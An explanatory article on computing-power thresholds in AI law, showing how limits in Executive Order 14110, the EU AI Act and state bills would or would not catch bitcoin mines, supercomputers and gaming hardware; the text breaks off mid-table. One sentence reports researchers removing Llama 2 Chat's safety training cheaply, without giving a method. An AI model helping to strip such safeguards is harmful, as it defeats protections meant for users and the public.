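# Writing AI rules based on computing power without catching bitcoin mining, scientific computing and gaming

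## Computing-power thresholds and the other activities that use as much computing

A computing-power threshold is the amount of computing above which a law, regulation or treaty proposal imposes obligations. A developer, chip seller or data-centre operator that exceeds it must report its computing, obtain a licence, take safety measures or, under the strictest proposals, stop. Thresholds are common in regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of the US Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from its record-keeping duties. Policymakers began applying computing-power thresholds to AI in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes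 that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its provider.

Bitcoin miners, national laboratories and video game players buy a lot of computing power, as AI developers do, so a limit based only on an amount of computing power can cover them too.

### Totals, rates and kinds of operation

"Compute", the field's shorthand for computing power, can mean either the total number of operations a computer performs over a whole job or the number it can perform each second. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP stands for the total and FLOP/s for the rate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs for a week.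 At that speed, reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 such chips.

People easily confuse total operations with operations per second. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* described the American limit as 10²⁶ operations "per second". A statute with the same error would apply to nobody, because reaching that speed would take around 320 billion A100 chips.

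Two estimates of a model's training compute are in common use, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either. The first starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The second starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

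C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numerical values) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the model. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the systemic-risk limit. The formula is an approximation for standard dense large language models, in which every parameter is active for every token. The guidelines allow an error of 30%.

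Computers also perform integer operations, which are arithmetic and logic on whole numbers. Most AI training today uses floating-point operations (FLOP), but Heim and Koessler expect that this could change, so they count operations of every type. Bitcoin mining uses only integer operations, so a limit on "operations" would cover it, but a limit on FLOP, read literally, would not. However, excluding integer operations to exempt miners would also let AI developers avoid the rule if they learned to train models with integers.

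### Why regulators measure compute

Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model is trained. A developer planning a training run knows roughly how large the model will be and how much data it will see, so it can estimate the compute in advance. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test, and user counts until it is released. Third parties also hold evidence of compute use. A cloud company, for example, knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long without looking at the customer's data or code. Compute also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million in 2024, well beyond the budget of a university group or a small start-up.

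Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and a few companies dominate key steps in making them. Measurement is less reliable in practice than in theory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the three jurisdictions it reviews all rely on developers' self-reported figures.

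Compute thresholds make sense only if compute is related to what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reproduce the pattern across 231 language models in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. The link to risk is less direct. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, each imperfectly. They conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, suitable for selecting models for closer examination but not for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

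Critics consider even that too generous. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted by ABC News, sees "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Newer training methods lend this objection some support. Erben and colleagues cite a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% of the original compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) provides a broader check, using some 7,000 saved model versions from 2022 to 2026. It estimates the best scores attainable at a given level of pre-training compute (the main, initial phase of training), fits the estimate to earlier models and tests it on later ones. The estimate held up on four of six tasks, with an error below 2%, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising.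 Compute therefore still helps predict capability, though more for some abilities than for others. Training compute also covers only part of a model's life, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model.

All of this evidence compares AI models with other AI models, so it gives no reason to think that 10²⁶ operations used for something else produce any capability. The case for compute as a measure therefore applies only when the computing is known to be AI training, and a limit on computing power alone does not require anyone to check this.

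### Training runs, chips and sites

Legislators can set a computing-power threshold for a training run, a chip or a site. The AI Act sets one for training runs, where the natural measure is the total number of operations. US export controls restrict sales of chips above a certain performance, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Executive Order 14110 covered sites as well as models. It required reports on computing clusters, which are groups of computers linked by a fast network so that they can work on one problem. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre with network links above 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, such a cluster would need eleven or twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

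Proposals for international agreements often combine the approaches. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Those four would forbid training above a set total, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of them also set a hardware speed at which licensing or monitoring would start, ranging from that of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips (roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

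Inspectors can check limits on chips and sites by counting hardware before anyone trains a model. But these limits are based on what a machine could do rather than how it is used. Heim and Koessler make this point about the executive order's cluster rule, which applied to the mere possession of infrastructure.

### Bitcoin mining, supercomputing and gaming

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared ledger of transactions, and mining is the competition to add the next block of entries. A miner combines the block with a trial number and runs the result twice through SHA-256, a scrambling function that turns any input into an output of fixed length, called a hash. If the hash falls below a target, the miner wins new bitcoins; if not, the miner tries another number. No known method is faster than guessing, but anyone can check a winning guess almost at once, which is why engineers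 call the scheme proof of work. As *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019) explains, the chance of winning is proportional to the number of hashes per second, and electricity reduces the profit, so miners look for hardware that computes the most hashes per unit of energy. They began with ordinary processors and turned to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel, in about September 2010. Reprogrammable chips followed in late 2011, and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips built for a single task, in 2013. *Modeling and Simulation of the Economics of Mining in the Bitcoin Market* (2016), which gives these dates, lists a graphics chip that computed 3.6 million hashes per second on 14 watts and an ASIC machine that computed 300 billion on 175 watts. The ASIC machine therefore computed more than 6,000 times as many hashes for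 the same energy, though the graphics chip was a small one. Miners gave up flexibility for this efficiency, because a bitcoin ASIC computes only SHA-256 hashes and cannot train a neural network.

Scientific supercomputers are much closer to AI. Laboratories use them to simulate weather, nuclear weapons, new materials and the flow of air over a wing, and nearly all of this work is floating-point arithmetic. When *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, by Xie, Davidson and colleagues, compared supercomputers with data centres full of ASICs, a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s was still a goal for science. The Frontier machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee reached it in 2022. Machines of this class consist largely of GPUs on a fast network, as do AI clusters. But simulations commonly use 64 bits for each number, because small errors accumulate over millions of steps,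 whereas AI training can use 16 or fewer. Some scientific work is itself AI. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an AI model, and its training took fewer than 10²³ operations. Executive Order 14110 set a lower limit, of 10²³, for models trained on biological sequence data, because such models might help to design weapons, and an exemption for "science" would have excluded them.

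Gaming hardware presents the opposite problem because the machines are small but very numerous. Manufacturers developed GPUs to draw images, which involves repeating the same arithmetic over many pixels, and around 2010 to 2012 researchers found that the design also suited neural networks. One gaming computer falls far below any of the limits above on training runs or sites, but a rule could still catch gaming hardware if it ranks individual chips by speed or adds up many machines in different places. Some miners also use gaming cards, so the same card may run a game in the evening and mine overnight. Designers of certain smaller cryptocurrencies chose hash functions that make ASICs uneconomic, and *A Standalone FPGA-based Miner for Lyra2REv2 Cryptocurrencies* (2019) describes GPUs as the cheaper and less risky choice for mining those.

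### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and the case for exclusions

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers activities it was not meant to govern, and under-inclusive when it misses activities it was. Heim and Koessler apply these terms to the level of the threshold, since a low one may cover harmless models and a high one may miss dangerous ones. Some error of this kind is unavoidable because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes, most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line. The three activities just described cause a different kind of error. Raising the threshold exempts small AI developers, but it does little to exempt a mining company or a national laboratory that computes on an industrial scale.

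The first of the five guardrails that Sastry and colleagues recommend for compute governance is to exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing. They want to protect privacy, since monitoring every computer would amount to surveillance, and to avoid the concentration of power that would come with state control over an essential resource. They also argue that the exclusion gives up little. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a well-targeted rule can leave nearly all other chips alone.

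The recommendation's exemption for small-scale computing is enough to protect gamers, and a size limit can provide it. But a size limit also misses some harmful uses. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with one GPU and $200, and Sastry and colleagues accept that harms of this sort need other policies. They also warn that someone might one day link many gaming GPUs to train a large model. Miners and laboratories depend on the recommendation's other exemption, for non-AI computing, which works only if a regulator can tell AI computing from the rest.

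The literature is less settled on that point than the recommendation suggests. Sastry and colleagues consider the computing behind the most advanced AI "reasonably easy to distinguish" through minimally intrusive inspections. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the matter as unsolved, although several people, including Heim, co-wrote both papers. One open question is which hardware properties best indicate that a chip suits AI rather than scientific, business or casual use. Candidates include arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips. Another is whether outside signals, such as how heavily the processors are working, can reliably sort a job into training, inference or non-AI work, even when a customer adds noise or splits the job between providers to disguise it. The two papers are compatible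 if an inspector who visits a huge data centre can usually tell what it is for, but a legal definition or an automatic monitor cannot yet do so reliably. A rule has to work mostly through definitions and monitors, because nobody will inspect every site.

Anyone drafting a computing-power threshold has to calculate which miners, laboratories and gamers a proposed number would cover, and then decide whether to apply it to training runs, chips or sites. Next, the drafter has to word exemptions so that AI developers cannot use them to avoid the rule, and include some way to check what the exempted machines are doing. Because ordinary computers keep getting faster, the drafter must also provide a way to change the number.

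## Working out what an unconditional threshold would catch

An unconditional threshold is a limit on computing power with no further condition about purpose, hardware or networking. To find out what one would catch, rearrange the hardware-based estimate of training compute to give the time a site takes to reach the limit:

T = N ÷ (n × r × u)

T is the time in seconds, N is the threshold in operations, n is the number of machines, r is each machine's top speed in operations per second, and u is the share of that speed the machine achieves. For AI chips and supercomputers, r is easy to look up. Makers of bitcoin mining machines quote hashes per second instead, so the first step is to work out how many operations are in a hash.

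### The operations in one bitcoin hash

SHA-256 is a public standard, and NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), issued by the US standards agency, sets out every step. The function processes its input in chunks of 64 bytes. It splits a chunk into sixteen words (whole numbers of 32 binary digits each) and expands these to 64 words. It then mixes the words, one per round, into eight running values, and finally adds the eight values it started with. The steps consist of additions, bit-by-bit logic (AND, XOR and NOT), and rotations and shifts, which move the digits of a word sideways. Counting each of these as one operation gives the following totals for one chunk:

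| Step | Repetitions | Additions | Logic | Rotations and shifts | Operations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the words | 48 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 624 |
| Mix in one word | 64 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 1,664 |
| Add a starting value | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Whole chunk | | | | | 2,296 |

A miner hashes the block header, an 80-byte summary of the proposed block, which fills two chunks after padding. A second pass of SHA-256 then hashes the 32-byte result, which fills a third chunk. Courtois, Grajek and Naik (2013) point out in *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* that, because the trial number miners vary is in the second chunk, a miner can process the first chunk once and reuse the result for all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) values of that number. That leaves two chunks per attempt at 2,296 operations each, so one bitcoin hash takes 4,592 operations, or about 4,600.

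This number depends on what counts as one operation. The standard defines a rotation as two shifts and an OR, and counting all three raises the total to about 6,900. On a mining chip, the wiring alone performs rotations and shifts, and leaving them out lowers the total to about 3,250. Programmers can also write the same logic in fewer steps. docs.rs' *bitcoin_hashes 0.20.0*, a software library for bitcoin, computes two of the functions in a combined seven operations instead of the standard's nine, which saves 256 operations per hash.

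Chip designers take further shortcuts. Courtois and colleagues skip rounds that do not depend on the trial number or cannot affect whether the trial succeeds, which reduces the work from two chunks to at most 1.89. Hanke (2016), in *AsicBoost*, describes a method that lets several attempts share one expansion of the words, and estimates that it saves up to a quarter of the work. That estimate assumes the expansion is a quarter of the total, but in the count above it is 624 operations out of 4,592, so the saving would be at most 14%. Together, these choices change the answer by a factor of two or three, which matters little.

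Bitmain's *S21 Product Manual* (2025) rates the S21, a widely sold ASIC machine, at 200 trillion hashes per second on 3,500 watts. At 4,592 integer operations per hash, that is 9.2 × 10¹⁷ integer operations per second. Together, 109 of these machines, drawing about 380 kilowatts, would exceed 10²⁰ operations per second, the threshold Executive Order 14110 set for computing clusters.

### Three example sites

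The first site is a liquid-cooled bitcoin mine with 10,000 machines, each computing 200 trillion hashes per second. It draws about 35 megawatts and performs 9.2 × 10²¹ integer operations per second. The standard S21 is air-cooled. Bitcoin News' *Bitmain unveils the new Antminer S21 series* lists the liquid-cooled model at 335 trillion hashes per second, so about 6,000 of those would match the mine's output.

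The second is a government science supercomputer that performs 1 to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (one to two exaFLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic and draws about 30 megawatts. Its closest real counterpart is El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which sustains 1.809 exaFLOP/s on 29.69 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, measures this speed by having each machine solve a very large set of linear equations. Frontier, Aurora and Germany's JUPITER Booster also fall between one and two exaFLOP/s, while China's LineShine, the current leader, is slightly above at 2.198.

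The third is an AI cluster of 50,000 H100-class GPUs. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster's top speed is 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. In training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so this example assumes 40% of top speed, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The cluster is modest by the standards of late 2026. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI for 96 large AI sites, which together have the computing power of 15.8 million H100s, an average of about 165,000 per site.

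### How long each site takes

Two larger groups of machines are useful for comparison. The first is the whole bitcoin network. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) puts its average daily speed in March 2026 at 840 to 1,600 quintillion hashes per second, the combined speed of 420 to 800 of the example mines. The second is a fleet of one million gaming cards, all running at full speed. Each card is assumed to run at 20 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which is a round number for a mid-range model, not a measured average.

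| Site or group | Operations per second | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | 9.2 × 10²¹ (integer) | 11 seconds | 18 minutes | 3 hours |
| Science supercomputer | 1–2 × 10¹⁸ (64-bit FLOP) | 14–28 hours | 58–116 days | 1.6–3.2 years |
| AI cluster | 2 × 10¹⁹ (16-bit FLOP) | 83 minutes | 6 days | 58 days |
| Whole bitcoin network | 3.9–7.3 × 10²⁴ (integer) | under 0.03 seconds | 1.4–2.6 seconds | 14–26 seconds |
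| One million gaming cards | 2 × 10¹⁹ (32-bit FLOP) | 83 minutes | 6 days | 58 days |

The AI cluster's times depend on the assumed 40%. It would take 77 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at 30% and 46 days at 50%. The mine's times depend on the hash count, and the alternative counts above would change its three hours to between two and a little over four. The order of the sites does not change in either case.

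The mine is the most extreme case by far. It uses only slightly more electricity than El Capitan but performs about 5,000 times as many operations, because a 32-bit XOR takes far less circuitry and energy than a 64-bit multiplication, and a mining chip does almost nothing except such simple operations. Raising the threshold cannot solve the problem, because the mine performs operations about 460 times as fast as the AI cluster. A limit high enough to let the mine run for a year would let the cluster train for about 460 years.

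Supercomputers are easier to keep below a threshold, at least when the rule counts 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan performs about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so it would stay below a limit of 10²⁶ operations per year, while the AI cluster would pass that limit in two months. A limit of 10²⁵ would catch a supercomputer of this class within four months, and a limit of 10²³ would catch it in little more than a day.

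The gaming fleet happens to equal the AI cluster because both examples use round numbers. In reality, the cards would be idle most of the day. If each owner played two hours a day, the fleet would need almost two years to reach 10²⁶. The fleet's total also matters only under a rule that adds up the computing power of machines in different places.

All these times assume that the regulator adds up everything a site computes from the day it opens. With no end date, any computer eventually passes any total. A training run has a beginning and an end, but mining has no obvious equivalent. Each hash attempt is independent of the others, so if the rule applied to each separate computation, the largest job in the mine would be a single hash of 4,600 operations. If the job were the whole network's search for one block, which typically takes ten minutes, it would come to between 2.3 and 4.4 × 10²⁷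 operations, far more than any limit now in use. A rule that sets a limit of "a total of 10²⁶ operations" without specifying what to count as one job could be read either way.

### Why the unit changes the answer

The word "operation" is almost as ambiguous. The Congressional Research Service describes the speed of the bitcoin network in "hashing operations" per second, counting a whole hash as one operation. A mine's lawyers could cite that usage. By that count, the example mine would perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about as many as the supercomputer, and would take 19 months rather than three hours to reach 10²⁶.

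Converting hashes into FLOP does not help. In May 2013, *Bitcoin network out-muscles top 500 supercomputers* (Siluk, 2013) reported an estimate that the bitcoin network had passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than eight times the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The estimate multiplied the network's hash rate by 12,700 FLOP per hash, but computing a hash involves no floating-point operations. *Bitcoin network speed 8 times faster than top 500 supercomputers combined* (Kurzweil Library, 2013) explains that the conversion rate was based on the floating-point work that miners' graphics cards could have done if they had not been mining. The rate was meaningful while miners used graphics cards, but Siluk notes that it dated from 2011 and that ASICs cannot perform FLOP.

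The same conversion fails badly when applied today, and a legislator who relied on it would be regulating capacity that does not exist. The 2013 estimate corresponds to about 82 trillion hashes per second for the entire network, less than half the speed of one S21. A single S21 would score 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, making one 3,500-watt machine faster than LineShine. The mistake persisted after ASICs had taken over. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin hash rate exceeds 1 EH/s for the first time* (2016) used a similar rate, about 10,800 FLOP per hash, and suggested that the network could in theory run a neural network a hundred times as powerful as a human brain.

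No better conversion rate is available, because the ratio between hashing and floating-point speed differs from chip to chip. Processors use mostly separate circuits for the two kinds of work. According to the Congressional Research Service, an Antminer S9, an older mining machine, computes 14 trillion hashes per second, and it would take more than half a million PlayStation 3 consoles to match that. Those consoles can also do an enormous amount of floating-point arithmetic, which the S9 can't do at all.

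The number of FLOP in a computation can depend on the hardware. Folding@home, a project that runs protein simulations on volunteers' computers, counts FLOP in two ways, so the same simulation has two different totals. According to its documentation, computing an exponential takes one FLOP on a GPU, which has a circuit for it, but many on an ordinary PC processor.

The largest differences come from precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less movement of data, so a chip can process more of them per second. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives the speed of Lux, an Oak Ridge machine built for both science and AI, as 317 petaFLOP/s (3.17 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit and 40 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit. The same hardware is therefore 126 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic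 as in 64-bit.

El Capitan's scores span a similar range. ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* reports 16.7 exaFLOP/s on a test that mixes low and high precision, about nine times its 64-bit score. On a third test, HPCG, which accesses memory frequently, as real simulations do, it reaches only 17.41 petaFLOP/s according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025), or about 1% of its 64-bit score.

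| Machine and measure | FLOP/s | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, HPCG | 1.74 × 10¹⁶ | 182 years |
| El Capitan, 64-bit TOP500 test | 1.81 × 10¹⁸ | 21 months |
| El Capitan, mixed precision | 1.67 × 10¹⁹ | 69 days |
| Lux, 64-bit | 3.17 × 10¹⁷ | 10 years |
| Lux, 8-bit | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 58 days |
| Lux, 4-bit | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 29 days |

The one-year limit therefore spares El Capitan only if the regulator counts 64-bit operations or measures what the machine actually did. If the rule counts what a machine could do in its fastest format, El Capitan is nearly equal to the example AI cluster. The choice of format can also reverse the ranking of two machines. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine, first in 64-bit arithmetic, came fourth in mixed precision with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, because it has no special circuits for short numbers.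 LineShine's theoretical peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s is also about a quarter above the speed it sustained in the 64-bit test, so a rule must specify whether it means peak or sustained speed.

A partial remedy is to weight each operation by the length of the numbers it uses, as US export controls do when they score chips. Lux's weighted 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are then equal, because it does twice as many 4-bit operations per second on numbers half as long. Both are still about eight times its weighted 64-bit speed.

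### Counting only floating-point operations

The obvious way to exempt bitcoin miners is to count only FLOP. The AI Act's threshold is in FLOP, whereas Executive Order 14110 counted operations of any kind. Counting only FLOP reduces the mine and the whole bitcoin network to zero in the table of sites, so miners don't need to apply for exemptions that inspectors would then have to verify.

The change leaves the times for the other two activities the same, because the supercomputer's work consists of FLOP, as does most of the gaming fleet's.

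It also creates the loophole that led Heim and Koessler to count every type of operation. A developer could benefit by replacing only some of the floating-point arithmetic. Almost all the operations in a training run are multiplications and additions inside large matrix calculations. If a developer learned to do 90% of a 10²⁶-operation run in 8-bit integers and kept floating-point numbers for the more sensitive remainder, the run would count as only 10²⁵ FLOP, well below a limit of 10²⁶, even though the model and the total number of operations were the same. For now, integers are more common in running finished models than in training them, since engineers often convert a model's parameters to short integers to make it cheaper to run. A FLOP limit that covered the running of models would therefore already miss some AI work.

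For this particular problem, a better unit is multiplications in any number format. The SHA-256 operations counted above include additions, logic, rotations and shifts, but no multiplications, so the bitcoin mine would still score zero. The rule would also cover AI training in integers. Developers could try to build multiplications out of shifts and additions, but today's AI chips get their speed from circuits for multiplying matrices, so developers would lose most of the performance they had paid for.

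Counting multiplications would not separate science from AI, however, because simulations use many of them too. Counting only operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer would work better, because it would exclude most 64-bit simulation and much of the arithmetic in games. A developer who switched to longer numbers to avoid the rule would train more slowly. But scientists also use short numbers where they can, which is why supercomputing has a mixed-precision test, and the laboratories increasingly train their own AI models. The change would help even less with a limit on capacity, since El Capitan can run at 16.7 exaFLOP/s regardless of how it is used. The choice of unit can remove bitcoin mining from a rule almost completely, but for machines that do both science and AI, the rule has to refer to the kind of work being done.

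## Tying the threshold to the training of an AI model

Rules usually specify the kind of work by counting only the operations used to train an AI model. The American and European thresholds for AI models all take this form. This also defines what counts as one job, which a total of 10²⁶ operations alone does not. The regulator adds up the operations used to train each model and ignores the machines' other work.

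### The rules in the United States and Europe

Executive Order 14110 was the first working example of such a threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). The order (Executive Office of the President, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023) applied its reporting duties to "any model that was trained" with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Both thresholds were provisional, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with fuller technical conditions.

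The EU's AI Act uses a threshold measured only in FLOP. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

Two American states use the executive order's higher threshold. *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn from the law firm Cravath, summarises both laws. California's SB 53 covers AI models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on broad data, designed for general output and able to adapt to many tasks. New York's RAISE Act, in the bill the article cites, adds the condition that the compute must have cost more than $100 million. It also covers models produced by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, if the original model meets both the compute and cost conditions. A US Treasury rule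 on investment in Chinese technology companies uses lower thresholds, because its purpose is to stop American money from helping a competitor.

| Rule | What it covers | Training compute above | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Any trained model | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological sequence data) | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | General-purpose AI models | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
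| California SB 53 | Broadly trained, general and adaptable AI models | 10²⁶ operations | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | AI models with over $100 million of compute, and models distilled from them | 10²⁶ operations | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Treasury investment rule | AI systems in certain transactions | 10²⁵ FLOP for a ban (10²⁴ for biological sequence data), 10²³ for notification | Took effect in January 2025 |

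The European rules are the furthest advanced in enforcement. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine model providers (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On 29 August, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set of requests, the office told more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data to provide them and to describe how they comply with EU copyright rules.

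### Why a bitcoin mine falls outside

The word "integer" in the executive order looks dangerous for miners, because a bitcoin mine does nothing but integer operations and the example mine performs 10²⁶ of them in three hours. But the order's conditions all had to hold at once. Comparing its words with three kinds of computing shows which of them protect the mine:

| Words of the order | Bitcoin mine | Weather simulation | Chess-playing AI |
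|---|---|---|---|
| "any model" | No | Yes, in the scientific sense | Yes |
| "that was trained" | No | No | Yes |
| More than 10²⁶ | Yes, after 3 hours | Yes, after 21 months on El Capitan | Only if the developer uses that much |
| "integer or floating-point operations" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the rule apply? | No | No | Yes, above 10²⁶ |

The mine fails the first two conditions because its machines have nothing to learn and no parameters to adjust, however many operations they perform. A miner changes the trial number but never the hash function, and a failed guess gives no clue about which number to try next. The mine also falls outside the order's definition of AI, which describes systems that perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to choose between options, none of which a mining machine does.

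The AI Act would apply to the mining company only if it trained a model, the model was general-purpose, the training used floating-point operations, and the company placed the model on the EU market. The mine meets none of these conditions. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Treasury rule also require an AI model or system, so they exclude a mine whether or not they count integer operations. The RAISE Act's cost condition doesn't change this, since a mine could spend $100 million on hashing without training anything.

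Miners therefore need no exemption, and regulators don't have to inspect mines to check that they qualify for one. The same applies to gaming cards rendering images. A training condition also removes the main reason for leaving integer operations out of the count. A rule that counts both integer and floating-point operations, but only when they are used to train a model, protects miners without letting developers avoid the threshold by training with integers. The AI Act still has that loophole, and adding "integer or" to Article 51(2) would close it without affecting miners.

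Tying the threshold to training also removes much of the confusion over number formats. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This works for a training run because the number of operations depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. Shorter numbers let the developer finish sooner but barely change that count. The same method would be a poor way to rate a machine, because its speed depends so much on the format.

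The order's separate threshold for computing clusters, which applied to hardware before anyone had trained a model on it, raises different problems.

### What counts as training, and as a model

This protection depends on two terms, "model" and "trained", and the executive order was imprecise about both. It defined an AI model as any part of an information system that applies AI and turns inputs into outputs by "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". Almost any program uses computational techniques. The order's definition of AI begins with machine-based systems that make predictions for objectives set by humans, which also describes weather forecasting software. The word "trained" most clearly excludes an ordinary forecasting simulation, because physicists write the simulation's equations instead of having a computer derive them from data.

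The order did not define "trained", and some scientific computing resembles training. Weather centres adjust the starting conditions of a simulation to fit the latest observations, using a method that works backwards from the errors much as a training program does. A hostile reader could call that training. The Commission's guidelines are more helpful because they count compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Starting conditions are not parameters, so that wording does not cover the weather centres' work.

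A threshold tied to training an AI model depends on the purpose of the computing, while an unconditional threshold applies regardless of purpose. Two jobs may use the same chips for the same number of operations, but only the one that trains an AI model will count. Someone also has to verify which job was run, which is a separate task from writing the definition.

Training by itself also doesn't imply a powerful general system. A laboratory can train a model to predict the weather, and a games company can train one to play chess. The order seems to have been aimed at general systems. Its reporting duties applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", defined as models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, a wide range of uses and a high level of performance at dangerous tasks. Yet the provisional threshold applied to "any model". Read literally, it would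 have covered a chess program trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although the developer could have replied that the duties as a whole were meant for dual-use foundation models.

Narrow models of that size are uncommon. An early count in Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* found that 7 of 81 models above 10²³ FLOP were trained on audio, images or game data with no language or text. But these few include much of the AI that scientists and games companies build, so a drafter who wants to spare those two groups needs a second condition.

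### How the European Commission separates general from narrow models

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not say how to measure either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore provide an indicator. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission treats language as a sign of generality because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other type of output.

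The number comes from a recital in the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data are general. The Commission estimated that eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Models with more parameters do not always take more compute. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls just below the indicator, while another with 600 million falls just above it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

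The Commission's consultation draft proposed a threshold ten times lower, at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after concluding that the smaller models in its original sample were research projects by universities and non-profit groups, which did not represent the models the Act should cover. The change therefore corrected an over-inclusion that particularly affected science. Even so, when the guidelines appeared, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold of 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

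A model that meets both parts of the indicator can still be too narrow to qualify, and the guidelines illustrate this with a series of hypothetical models. Each of the following uses 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the indicator:

| What the model does | Does it generate a listed type of output? | General-purpose? |
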